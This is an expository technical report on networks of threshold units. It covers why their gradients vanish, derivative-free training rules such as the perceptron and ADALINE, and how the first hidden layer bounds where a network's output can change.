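# Where Networks of Threshold Units Have Gradients, and How They Are Trained Without Them

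## Threshold units and what it means for a gradient to exist

A threshold unit is a simple model of a neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs one of two values depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Networks of these units are among the oldest neural networks, and their two-valued signals take little memory and computation, but they are awkward to train. Most modern networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to the slope of an error with respect to that weight. For the weights that feed a threshold unit, this slope is zero wherever it exists.

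Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters today. In *Three Decades of Activations*, a survey of 400 functions that units can apply to their weighted sums, Kunc and Kléma (2024) regard the threshold as important mainly for historical reasons, because gradient methods cannot use it. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) treats training threshold units as a current engineering problem for binary networks and spiking networks, whose units communicate by pulses.

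### Units, layers and losses

A unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ has a weight for each input, w₁, …, wₙ, and one further number b, the bias. From these it forms its pre-activation

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and compares z with zero. A step unit outputs H(z), where H(z) = 1 if z > 0 and H(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0. A sign unit outputs +1 and −1 in the same two cases, which makes its output 2H(z) − 1, so every statement below about the jumps and slopes of one carries over to the other with a factor of two. The bias does the work of the threshold: a sum exceeds t exactly when the sum minus t is positive, so b = −t.

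*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes a unit with two inputs, both with weight −2, and a bias of 3. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, its pre-activations are 3, 1, 1 and −1, so it outputs 1 except when both inputs are 1. This is the logical operation NAND, from which every other can be built, so networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. A single unit cannot compute them all. The standard counterexample, given in Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs for which a unit outputs 1 lie on one side of a straight line, and no straight line has 01 and 10 on one side and 00 and 11 on the other. Two layers of units can compute XOR by taking the AND of a NAND and an OR.

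A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021) write a network with k hidden layers as k repetitions of an affine map (weighted sums plus biases) followed by H on every coordinate, and then a final affine map with no threshold. That final map is the readout layer, and its output can be any real number. The activation pattern of an input is the list of zeros and ones that the hidden units produce for it.

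Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For an input x with desired output y, a common choice is ½(output − y)². The empirical loss is the average of this over a finite training set, and the population loss is its expected value over the distribution from which the data come. Let L be either of these and θ the list of all weights and biases. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of L in each entry of θ with the other entries held still, and gradient descent repeats the update

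θ → θ − ε∇L,

where ε is a small positive number, the learning rate. Hanada derives the reason it works from a Taylor expansion: one update changes the loss by −ε|∇L|², plus terms of order ε², so for small enough ε the loss falls. The argument needs a gradient that exists and is not zero. Where ∇L = 0 the update leaves θ where it was.

### The value at zero

Papers differ on what a unit outputs when z is exactly 0. This report uses H(0) = 0, so a unit outputs 1 only when z is positive. Hanada uses the same convention, as do Khalife and colleagues, and Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*. Kunc and Kléma instead set H(0) = 1 and give the sign function a third value, 0, at zero. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, requires the programmer to supply the value when calling its step function, *torch.heaviside*.

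For a unit that receives real-valued data, the choice of H(0) affects only inputs exactly on the boundary. It can matter more deeper in a network, because a unit fed by other threshold units may have a pre-activation of zero over a whole region. *A new Uncertainty Principle in Machine Learning* (2026) builds the logical AND of two conditions, a > 0 and b > 0, as H(H(a) + H(b) − 1). When just one condition holds, the outer pre-activation is exactly 0, so the formula correctly outputs 0 if H(0) = 0. If H(0) = 1, the same formula computes OR.

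H jumps at zero whatever value we choose for H(0), because H is 0 just below zero and 1 just above it, and no single value can equal both.

### The slope of a step

The derivative of H at z is the limit of the difference quotient

(H(z + h) − H(z)) / h

as h shrinks to zero, and it exists only if the quotient approaches the same finite number for positive and for negative h.

At z = 0.3, any h smaller than 0.3 in size leaves z + h positive, so the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0 and the quotient is 0. The quotient is also 0 at any other nonzero z once h is smaller in size than the distance from z to 0, so the derivative at every such z is exactly zero.

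The step has no derivative at z = 0 because the quotient has no finite limit as h approaches 0. For negative h the numerator is 0 − 0, so the quotient is 0. For positive h the numerator is 1 − 0, so the quotient is 1/h, which grows without bound as h shrinks (it is 10 at h = 0.1 and 1,000 at h = 0.001). Setting H(0) = 1 swaps the two sides, and setting H(0) = ½ makes the quotient unbounded on both. Hanada notes that one could use the left derivative, which does exist at 0, but it is zero like the derivative everywhere else, so it is no use for training. Mathematicians also give the step a generalised derivative, the Dirac delta, but it has a numerical meaning only inside an integral, so it supplies no slope for a single update.

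### Functions with finitely many values

Every function with only finitely many values behaves as H does, however many layers it takes to compute. We need two terms to state this precisely. A function f is locally constant at a point p if it equals f(p) throughout some ball of positive radius around p. The ball can be arbitrarily small, so H is locally constant at 0.3 and at one billionth, but not at 0. A property holds almost everywhere if the points where it fails form a set of zero volume, which means zero length on a line and zero area in a plane. Examples of such sets are a single point on a line and a straight line in a plane.

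If f takes only finitely many values, then continuity, local constancy and differentiability at a point are equivalent, and the gradient is zero wherever they hold.

If f has only one value, there is nothing to show. Otherwise, let δ be the smallest gap between two different values of f, which is positive because f has finitely many values. Suppose f is continuous at p. Then f stays less than δ away from f(p) in some ball around p. Every other value of f is at least δ away from f(p), so f equals f(p) throughout the ball and is locally constant at p. Its difference quotients at p are therefore zero for all small h, so f is differentiable at p with gradient zero. Differentiability at p implies continuity at p, so the three conditions are equivalent.

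At each point, therefore, either a threshold network's gradient is zero or its function jumps, so the slope is never small but informative.

The proof depends on there being a smallest gap. Consider the function that is 0 at x = 0 and equals 1/4ⁿ whenever |x| is greater than 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and at most 1/2ⁿ. Its graph is a staircase that never rises above the parabola 4x², so at 0 it is continuous and has derivative zero. Yet it is not constant on any interval around 0, because there are infinitely many steps near 0 and the gaps between them shrink toward zero, so no gap is the smallest.

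The proof also doesn't limit how many jumps there are. A function that is 1 at rational numbers and 0 at all others has only two values but jumps everywhere, so its gradient exists nowhere. Threshold networks, by contrast, are piecewise constant functions of their input, as Khalife and colleagues observe. Finitely many flat-sided regions cover the input space, and the output is constant in the interior of each. The boundaries have zero volume, so the gradient with respect to the input exists and is zero almost everywhere.

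### Varying the input and varying the weights

The output of a network depends on its input and on its weights, and one can ask for the slope in either.

When the weights are fixed and only the input varies, a last hidden layer of m threshold units can produce at most 2ᵐ patterns. The readout layer turns each pattern into one number, so the output takes at most 2ᵐ values even though it is not thresholded itself. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) works through an example with sign units and six inputs, two of them set to 2 and 3 and the other four all equal to c. The two pre-activations in the first layer are 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which cross zero at c = −1 and c = −1.5. These two points divide the values of c into three intervals, and the state of the whole network is constant within each.

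During training, the data are fixed and the weights vary. For one training input and a fixed readout layer, the output again takes at most 2ᵐ values as the hidden weights range over all real numbers. With N training inputs, the empirical loss takes at most 2ᵐᴺ values. Because this number is finite, the gradient of the empirical loss with respect to the hidden weights is zero wherever it exists.

The readout weights are an exception to this result. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's zeros and ones, so it varies smoothly with these weights, and they have ordinary gradients. The result also does not apply to the population loss, because an average over infinitely many inputs can take a continuum of values. Yin and colleagues point out that the expected gradient of the loss on a sample therefore differs from the gradient of the expected loss.

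A threshold unit can have a slope in its weight at a point where it has none in its input. For example, a unit with one input x, weight 1 and bias 0 has no slope in x at x = 0, because its output jumps there. But if x is held at 0, the pre-activation is 0 for every weight, so the output is constant in the weight and the slope in the weight exists and is zero.

### The kink of a ReLU

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), which is 0 for negative z and z for positive z. Like H, it has no derivative at 0, because its difference quotient there is 0 from the left and h/h = 1 from the right. But both values are finite and the function is continuous, so its graph has a kink at 0 instead of a jump. A ReLU also takes infinitely many values, so the argument about smallest gaps does not apply to it, and its slope is 1 for every positive z.

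Hanada dismisses the ReLU's kink because the chance of hitting exactly 0 is zero. The same could be said of the step, but it would not help, because the step's entire rise happens at z = 0. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the ReLU has slope 0 for half the interval and slope 1 for the other half, so integrating the slope gives 1, which is how much the function rises. The step also rises by 1 over this interval, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, which leaves out only the point z = 0, so integrating the slope gives 0.

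The weights at which a ReLU network may have no gradient are also those that make some pre-activation zero. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) explains that if a training input gives a unit a nonzero pre-activation, its sign stays the same under any small enough change of the weights. If the pre-activation is exactly zero, the slope depends on the direction of the change. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) finds that the loss is smooth near any weights for which no pre-activation is zero. Away from these boundaries, a threshold network computes a constant around almost every input, while a ReLU network usually has nonzero slopes. Armenta (2026) notes in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that the ReLU network computes an affine function on the region surrounding almost every input.

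### One unit and one weight

A training problem with one adjustable weight shows the difference. Let a unit have one input, x = 1, a bias fixed at −1 and a weight w, so that z = w − 1, and let the desired output be 1. The loss of the step unit is ½(H(w − 1) − 1)². It is constant at ½ for w ≤ 1, then jumps down to 0 and stays there for all w > 1.

Gradient descent from w = 0 computes a slope of zero and stays at 0, whatever the learning rate. It also stays at w = 0.99, where increasing w by 0.02 would remove the error. The slope is zero at w = 1.5 too, but there the error is already zero, so we cannot tell from the gradient alone whether any error remains.

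If a ReLU replaces the step, the loss is still flat to the left of w = 1, so training from w = 0 still fails. But to the right of 1, the loss becomes ½(w − 2)², a parabola with its minimum at w = 2. At w = 1.5 the slope is −0.5, and an update with learning rate 0.5 moves w to 1.75.

More training data gives the step unit's loss more plateaus. If we add a second training input, x = 2, with desired output 0, its pre-activation is 2w − 1, so the unit's output for it is correct for w up to ½ and wrong above that. The empirical loss is now ¼ for w up to ½, rises to ½ between w = ½ and w = 1, and returns to ¼ above w = 1. As w increases from 0, the first jump in the loss is therefore upward.

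For a smooth unit, the slopes predict how much a small change in the weights will alter the output. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* points out that in a network of threshold units, a small change can make one unit "completely flip", which may change the network's behaviour on all the other training images. Minsky's 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* named this kind of landscape the "Mesa Phenomenon". The paper discusses machine problem-solving in general, where a small change in a parameter usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. A search that takes small steps then wanders aimlessly, while steps long enough to be informative are too long for hill-climbing, the step-by-step search for improvement that includes gradient descent.

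## Training one threshold unit without a derivative, 1943 to the 1960s

The earliest threshold networks did not learn. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts modelled a neuron as an all-or-none unit that fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once and no inhibitory input is. They wanted to know which logical expressions a network of these units can compute, and they assumed that the network's structure does not change with time. They argued that a network whose connections change through learning can be replaced by an equivalent fictitious network with fixed connections, but added that this equivalence was formal and did not explain how learning happens.

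Fifteen years later, *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a model of the brain that learns. Light-sensitive points on a "retina" connect at random to a middle layer of threshold units with fixed thresholds, which drive the response units. Each unit in the middle layer has an adjustable value that sets how strongly it affects the response. Units that are active when a response occurs gain value, which makes the same response to the same picture more likely next time. Rosenblatt compared three versions of this rule, none of which needs a derivative: active units simply gain value, share a fixed total gain, or gain at the expense of inactive units.

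The perceptron rule, as it is now called, works by correcting errors. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) dates the rule's first presentation to 1960. It trains only the last unit of Rosenblatt's machine, which takes its inputs from the fixed random layer.

### The perceptron rule

Take a step unit with weights w and bias b, and a training input x with target t, which is 0 or 1. If the output is correct, the rule changes nothing. If the output is 0 and should be 1, the rule adds x to the weights and 1 to the bias. If the output is 1 and should be 0, it subtracts them. One formula covers all the cases:

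w → w + (t − H(z)) x,  b → b + (t − H(z)).

A correction moves z for that input by |x|² + 1 in the right direction. This may not change the output, so Rosenblatt also used a variant that adds or subtracts the smallest whole multiple of x that will change it.

Suppose we train a unit with two inputs to compute OR, which is 0 for the input 00 and 1 for the other three. We start with all weights at zero and present 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order, repeatedly. The rule makes four corrections:

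| Pass | Input | Target | z | New w₁, w₂, b | Inputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 00 |
| 2 | 00 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 00 |
| 3 | 00 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |

At the start every output is 0, which is wrong for three inputs. After the four corrections, the number of wrong outputs is 1, 1, 1 and 0 in turn. Each of the two corrections in the second pass fixes the output for one input but makes the output for another wrong, so a method that accepted only changes that reduce the number of errors would have rejected both.

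### Why the corrections come to an end

A correction may not reduce the number of errors, so a proof that training ends has to track some other quantity. The proof is simpler if we treat the bias as one more weight, whose input is always 1. Let W = (w, b), and for each training input let v = (x, 1) if the target is 1 and v = −(x, 1) if the target is 0. The unit then makes a mistake only when W·v ≤ 0, and each correction replaces W with W + v.

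Suppose that some weight vector u of length 1 classifies every training input correctly with a margin γ > 0, meaning that u·v ≥ γ for every training input v. Let R be the length of the longest v. If training starts from W = 0, the rule makes at most R²/γ² corrections.

Each correction raises u·W by u·v, which is at least γ, so after k corrections u·W ≥ kγ. The squared length of W, meanwhile, cannot grow quickly:

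|W + v|² = |W|² + 2W·v + |v|² ≤ |W|² + R²,

because W·v is not positive at a mistake. After k corrections, therefore, |W| ≤ R√k. As u has length 1, u·W cannot exceed |W|, which gives kγ ≤ R√k, and so k ≤ R²/γ².

In the OR example, the vector (2, 2, −1) has an inner product of at least 1 with every v. Its inner product with W rises to 1, 2, 3 and 4 over the four corrections, even while the number of errors does not change. Dividing this vector by its length, 3, gives a margin of 1/3. The longest v has squared length R² = 3, so the bound is 27 corrections, far more than the four needed.

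*On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (Novikoff, 1963) gives this argument, allowing any starting weights and a positive threshold that W·v must exceed. By then the theorem was, in Novikoff's words, "one of the most often re-proved results in the field", and early statements of it had been unclear enough to make people doubt that it was true. The bound does not depend on the number or order of the training inputs, provided that each input keeps recurring until training ends. Widrow and Lehr note that when the weights start at zero, the learning rate does not affect training time either, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves every output unchanged.

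The proof covers only data that a single unit can classify. If we change the target for 11 to 0, OR becomes XOR, and the same procedure, started from zero, falls into a cycle. From the third pass on, the unit misclassifies each of the four inputs when its turn comes, and the four corrections add up to zero, so every pass ends with the weights −1, 0 and the bias 1. Yet the weights 1, 1 with bias 0 would get three of the four inputs right. Widrow and Lehr write that on any data that cannot be separated, the rule never stops and often fails to find weights with few errors, even when they exist.

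### The rule as a chain rule with one factor changed

The perceptron rule looks like gradient descent, and one substitution turns one into the other. For the loss ½(H(z) − t)², the chain rule gives the slope in the weights as

(H(z) − t) · H′(z) · x.

The middle factor, H′(z), is zero wherever it exists, so the product is zero there too. If we replace H′(z) with 1, the product becomes (H(z) − t)x, and a gradient descent step with learning rate 1 is exactly the perceptron update.

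Yin and colleagues describe the rule in this way, and Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, trace what is now called the identity surrogate back to it. This surrogate treats the step in the backward calculation as if it were the function z itself, with slope 1 everywhere. Widrow and Lehr instead class the perceptron rule as an error-correction rule, which fixes the response to the current input, and use "gradient rule" only for methods that aim to reduce the average squared error.

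The substitution explains the form of the update but not why it works. Novikoff's proof relies on one vector u having a positive inner product with every correction, and it uses no loss function. Yin and colleagues point out that the perceptron's guarantees do not generalise to the network they study, which has two trainable layers.

### Measuring the error before the threshold

*Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) appeared a few months after the perceptron rule and described a training method that avoids the step's derivative. The operator of their machine, ADALINE (for "adaptive linear"), set a pattern on a 4 × 4 array of switches and turned knobs to adjust 17 weights, including the bias. The machine output the sign of the pre-activation z, but training used the error d − z, where d is the desired output, +1 or −1.

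The loss is then ½(d − z)², which does not contain the threshold. It is a quadratic function of the weights, shaped like a bowl, and its gradient is −(d − z)x. Gradient descent gives

w → w + ε(d − z)x,

and the same for the bias, with 1 in place of x. With 17 inputs of +1 or −1, counting the constant one, a learning rate of 1/17 brings the error on the current pattern to exactly zero, and this is how the operator adjusted the machine. The method is now known as LMS, for least mean squares. According to Widrow and Lehr, it existed for several months as a way of reducing errors before anyone noticed that it follows a gradient.

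The drawback is that the loss no longer measures how many answers are wrong. Suppose a unit has one input, and the desired output is −1 at x = 0 and x = 1, and +1 at x = 2 and x = 9. Any boundary between 1 and 2 classifies all four points correctly, and the perceptron rule would find one. But z = 0.2x − 0.6 has the smallest mean squared error, and its boundary is at x = 3, which puts the point x = 2 on the wrong side. This happens because of the point x = 9. The unit z = 2x − 3 classifies every point correctly, but its pre-activation at x = 9 is 15 and the desired value is 1, so ADALINE's loss treats this as a very large error even though the output is right.

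Widrow and Hoff argued that reducing the mean squared error also reduces the probability of a wrong output, assuming the errors d − z are Gaussian with mean zero. They conceded in a footnote that other weights, for which the mean error is not zero, might make fewer mistakes. In one experiment, they made 100 noisy versions of four 3 × 3 letter shapes by flipping squares at random, and trained ADALINE slowly on all of them, after which it misclassified 12. They called this the best unit for the task, but given the footnote, it is the best only in squared error, and other weights may have made fewer mistakes.

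ADALINE does better on data that cannot be separated, because its weights settle near the bottom of the bowl, while the perceptron rule keeps changing them. Mays combined the two methods in a PhD thesis that Widrow and Lehr describe. One of Mays's rules applies the ADALINE update only if the output is wrong or z lies in a narrow band around zero, called the dead zone. In the example above, this rule would stop changing the weights in response to x = 9 once z there was above the dead zone. Mays proved that the rule separates any separable data in finitely many steps if the dead zone extends less than 1 on either side of zero and the learning rate, scaled by the squared length of the input, is at most 2.

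### The cells of weight space

A unit's weights and bias can be pictured as one point W in a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of inputs plus one. For a given training input, the condition z = 0 defines a hyperplane through the origin. The unit outputs 1 for that input if W is on one side of the hyperplane and 0 if W is on the other. N training inputs give N hyperplanes, which cut the space into cone-shaped cells. All the outputs are constant inside a cell, so the number of errors is also constant and its gradient is zero.

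The vector v in the perceptron rule is perpendicular to the hyperplane of its input and points to the side where the output is correct. A correction therefore moves W straight towards that hyperplane, or off it to the correct side if W is already on it. The gradient of the loss does not give this direction. If any weights give zero errors with no pre-activation at zero, all such weights form a single cell, because they lie on the correct side of every hyperplane.

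Different cells give different outputs, since two points in different cells lie on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane. Counting the cells therefore counts the ways in which one unit can label the N inputs. If the inputs are in general position, which for points in the plane means that no three lie on a line, the number is

L(N, d) = 2 [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This formula is usually credited to a paper that Thomas Cover published in 1965. It already appears in Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, which lists several earlier proofs and traces their method to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

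The proof adds one hyperplane at a time. The N existing hyperplanes cut the new one into L(N, d−1) pieces, because the new hyperplane is itself a space with one dimension fewer. Each piece splits one old cell into two, so

L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1).

With one hyperplane there are two cells, and repeated use of this equation gives the formula.

Four points in the plane and a unit with a bias have N = 4 and d = 3, so the number of labelings is 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The recurrence shows where this comes from. Three planes through the origin make 8 cells. They cut the fourth plane into 6 sectors, each of which splits one cell, and 8 + 6 = 14. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four points, so two are missing. For the corners of a square these are XOR and its complement, the exclusive NOR. The reason is that any weights satisfy

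z(01) + z(10) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = z(00) + z(11).

For XOR, both terms on the left must be positive and neither term on the right can be positive, which is impossible. XOR's complement fails the same way, with the sides exchanged.

As points are added, the labelings a threshold unit cannproduce soon outnumber those it can. With 20 points in the plane, it can produce 382 of the 1,048,576 labelings. Cover showed that exactly half are possible when there are twice as many points as weights, and proposed two patterns per weight as the unit's natural capacity for random labels. Widrow and Lehr observe that a unit can often learn many more patterns in practical problems, because those patterns have regularities.

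### Units without targets

The perceptron rule cannot train the hidden units of a two-layer network for XOR, because it needs a target for each unit it corrects, and the training data give targets only for the output. Suppose the output is the AND of two hidden units, and both output 1 for the input 11, so the network outputs 1 instead of 0. Changing either one's output to 0 would correct the error, but the training example does not determine which one to change, and the wrong choice may cause errors on other inputs.

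Widrow and Hoff's group dealt with this in the early 1960s by choosing the unit that was easiest to change. Their network, Madaline, had a trained layer of ADALINEs followed by a fixed logical operation such as AND, OR or a majority vote. If three units in a five-unit majority vote output −1 and the desired result is +1, flipping one of the three is enough. The rule picks the one whose pre-activation is closest to zero and trains it with +1 as its target. If four or five units output −1, the rule flips as many as the vote requires, again starting with those closest to zero. The aim is to correct the output while disturbing what the network has already learned as little as possible.

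This worked well in simulations, according to Widrow and Lehr, but it had no guarantee like the perceptron's. William Ridgway found that presenting the patterns in a fixed order could make the weights cycle, so the order had to be random, and even then training could stop at a local optimum. The method also needed a fixed output stage, because otherwise it is hard to work out which flips will correct the result. *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons* (Kesten, 1963) shows that Rosenblatt's group was also working on deeper networks. At Stanford, attempts to train several layers failed, and Widrow's laboratory turned to adaptive filters for signal processing. It returned to the problem in 1987 with a second Madaline rule, which trains every layer. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer use of the chain rule, was popular by then, but it could not train these networks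 because the sign function is not differentiable, as Winter and Widrow explain in *Madaline Rule II*.

In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied the limits of threshold units by classifying geometric properties, such as convexity, according to the kind of computation needed to recognise them. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) developed this into a theory of one threshold unit that adds up evidence from many fixed detectors, each of which depends on only part of a picture. They proved that to compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, at least one detector must depend on all the points. XOR is parity for two points, and H(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) computes it using a detector for the product x₁x₂. They also proved that no fixed limit on the number of points per detector is enough to decide whether figures of every size are connected.

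These results limit what a single trained unit can do with restricted inputs, but not what networks with hidden units can compute. They are consistent with the perceptron's convergence theorem, to which the book devotes a chapter, because that theorem guarantees a solution only where one exists. Widrow and Lehr regard the narrow range of a single unit as partly a strength, because a unit that cannot fit every labeling is more likely to generalize from the examples it does fit. The book did not prove that hidden units cannot be trained, but in 1969 nobody had a training rule for them with a guarantee like the perceptron's.

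## The inputs at which a multilayer threshold network changes its output

If a threshold network's weights are fixed, its first hidden layer alone determines the inputs at which its output can change, however many hidden layers follow.

### Only the first layer draws boundaries

Let the input x consist of d real numbers (d no longer counts the bias), and let the first hidden layer have n units with pre-activations zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The inputs with zᵢ(x) = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a point if d = 1 and a line if d = 2. A unit whose weights are all zero has a constant output and no hyperplane, so we can ignore it.

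If an input p lies on none of the hyperplanes, each zᵢ(p) is nonzero, and zᵢ keeps its sign at every input closer to p than |zᵢ(p)|/|wᵢ|. The smallest of these n distances is positive, and the first layer's activation pattern is the same at every input closer to p than that. The second layer receives only this pattern, so its outputs do not change either, and the same holds for each later layer and for the readout. The network's output is therefore locally constant at p.

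The discontinuity set, the set of inputs at which the output is not continuous, therefore lies inside the union of the first layer's hyperplanes, whatever the depth. Because the output has finitely many values, its gradient in x is undefined exactly on the discontinuity set. Khalife and colleagues prove a layer-by-layer version, in which a unit in any later layer can jump only where some unit in the layer before it jumps.

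These hyperplanes cut the input space into open cells, and all inputs in a cell share a pattern. Later layers can merge cells by giving them the same output, but they cannot split one. The number of distinct patterns therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next, as Leblanc and Germain (2022) observe in *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*. Later layers can also keep all the cells separate, because a threshold unit can copy a zero or one using the identity H(b − ½) = b. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) uses this identity to carry values through many layers.

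The argument fails if a later unit also receives the input directly. For example, a second-layer unit with z = H(x) + x − 2 changes its output at x = 1, although the only first-layer boundary is at x = 0.

### Counting the cells

In the plane, a new line that crosses k earlier lines at k different points consists of k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one cell in two. Three lines therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 cells, and ten lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. In d dimensions, the maximum for n hyperplanes is

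C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

The proof follows the one for Cover's count of labelings, except that these hyperplanes need not pass through the origin. Pan and Srikumar (2015), in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, credit the formula to Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 work. Hyperplanes in general position make the maximum number of cells, while parallel lines or three lines through one point make fewer.

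Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, so with two inputs at least 968 of them never occur. This count holds even if some patterns occur only on the hyperplanes themselves. If we choose one input for each pattern that occurs and raise every unit's threshold by a small enough amount, the chosen inputs keep their patterns, because a pre-activation of 0 becomes negative and the unit still outputs 0. The chosen inputs now all lie inside cells, so the bound applies to their patterns too. The bound no longer rules out any patterns when the input has at least as many dimensions as the layer has units, because the sum is then 2ⁿ.

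*Time to Spike?* (Nguyen, Araya and colleagues, 2025) counts regions in small spiking networks, which are ordinary threshold networks when they run for a single time step. With two inputs and three first-layer units, the largest count over five random initialisations was 7, the theoretical maximum. The second layer merged these 7 regions into 4. With four units, the first layer made 10 regions out of a possible 11. After training on two classes that a straight line separates, it made 6, since a simple task does not need many.

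When a spiking network runs for T time steps on a fixed input, each first-layer unit can contribute up to T(T + 1)/2 parallel hyperplanes instead of one, and the later layers still add none.

### Limits that depth cannot remove

Later layers cannot split a cell, so two training inputs in the same cell always get the same output. If their targets are 0 and 1, the best common output is ½, and their mean squared error is at least ¼ whatever the later weights are. Leblanc and Germain state that, for a whole training set, the mean squared error is at least the average variance of the targets within each cell, weighted by the number of training inputs in the cell.

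The number of first-layer units also limits how well a network can approximate a smooth function. Suppose the target is f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1. The output of a first layer with n units changes at most n times, so the network's output is constant on some interval of length at least 1/(n + 1). The error somewhere on that interval is at least half its length, so an accuracy of 0.01 needs at least 49 first-layer units, however many layers the network has. Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for straight-line functions of any slope.

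Nguyen and colleagues also tested the limit on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their networks had only 20 units in the first hidden layer, and they widened the later layers from 20 units to 200. Training accuracy rose by about 7% in spiking networks with very few time steps, compared with about 21% in a conventional network of the same shape and about 30% in a spiking network with 16 time steps. They attribute the small gain to a first layer that makes too few regions, but the cell bound alone does not establish this. The images have 3,072 input values, so 20 hyperplanes can make 2²⁰ cells, or over a million, for 50,000 training images. The first layer may have arranged its cells poorly rather than made too few, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy also depends on the training process.

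### Why later ReLU layers can draw new boundaries

A ReLU also changes its behaviour at z = 0, but for positive z it passes on the value of z and not just its sign. Later layers can therefore distinguish inputs within a cell. Let two first-layer units compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and let a second-layer unit have

z = 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂).

z is zero on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, on x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, and on x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative. These pieces form one bent line through the interiors of three of the four quadrants that the first layer makes. If step units replace the two ReLUs, z becomes 1 − H(x₁) − H(x₂), which can change only on the axes.

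*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) explains the general case. Within one first-layer cell, a second-layer unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so the unit's boundary there is part of a hyperplane. The affine function differs from cell to cell, but the pieces of the boundary meet at the cell boundaries because a ReLU network is continuous. The same holds at each further layer, and *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows by induction that the final regions are convex polytopes.

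The number of regions in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with one input and four ReLUs per layer, in which each layer computes a zigzag that runs between 0 and 1 four times. Feeding the zigzag into itself gives 4ᴸ linear pieces after L layers, or 64 after three. A threshold network with one input and four first-layer units has at most five intervals, however many layers follow.

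Threshold networks can still reproduce the bent line above, but they need more units. The inputs with z > 0 are those with x₁ < 1, x₂ < 1 and x₁ + x₂ < 1, so replacing the two ReLUs takes three threshold units. Pan and Srikumar generalise this to networks with one hidden layer of n ReLUs (n at least 2) whose output weights all have the same sign, followed by a threshold. With at least n input dimensions, 2ⁿ − 1 hidden threshold units are always enough to replace the ReLUs, and some networks need that many.

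Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, add a penalty that keeps pre-activations small early in training. This pulls the boundaries of units at every depth towards the data and creates more regions there. In a threshold network, such a penalty could create new cells only through the first layer.

### A network that recognises a triangle

The discontinuity set can be much smaller than the union of the hyperplanes. Let the input have two coordinates, and let three hidden units test whether x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂ are positive. The output unit outputs 1 when the sum of their outputs exceeds 2.5, which happens only when all three output 1. The network therefore outputs 1 only inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its output changes only on the triangle's sides, not on the rest of the three lines.

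The three lines make seven cells, the maximum:

| Cell | Hidden outputs | Sum | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the triangle | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Across the slanted edge | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Across the bottom edge | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Across the left edge | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Beyond the corner (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beyond the corner (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beyond the corner (0, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

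The pattern 0, 0, 0 is missing because x₁ and x₂ cannot add up to 1 or more if neither is positive.

The first hidden unit jumps everywhere on the line x₁ = 0. Crossing this line from left to right below the triangle changes the pattern from 0, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 1, and crossing it above the triangle changes 0, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 0. The network outputs 0 for all four patterns. The crossing enters the triangle and changes the output only between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The same is true of the other two lines, so the discontinuity set consists of the triangle's three edges, including the corners. Elsewhere on the three lines, the output is locally constant and its gradient is zero.

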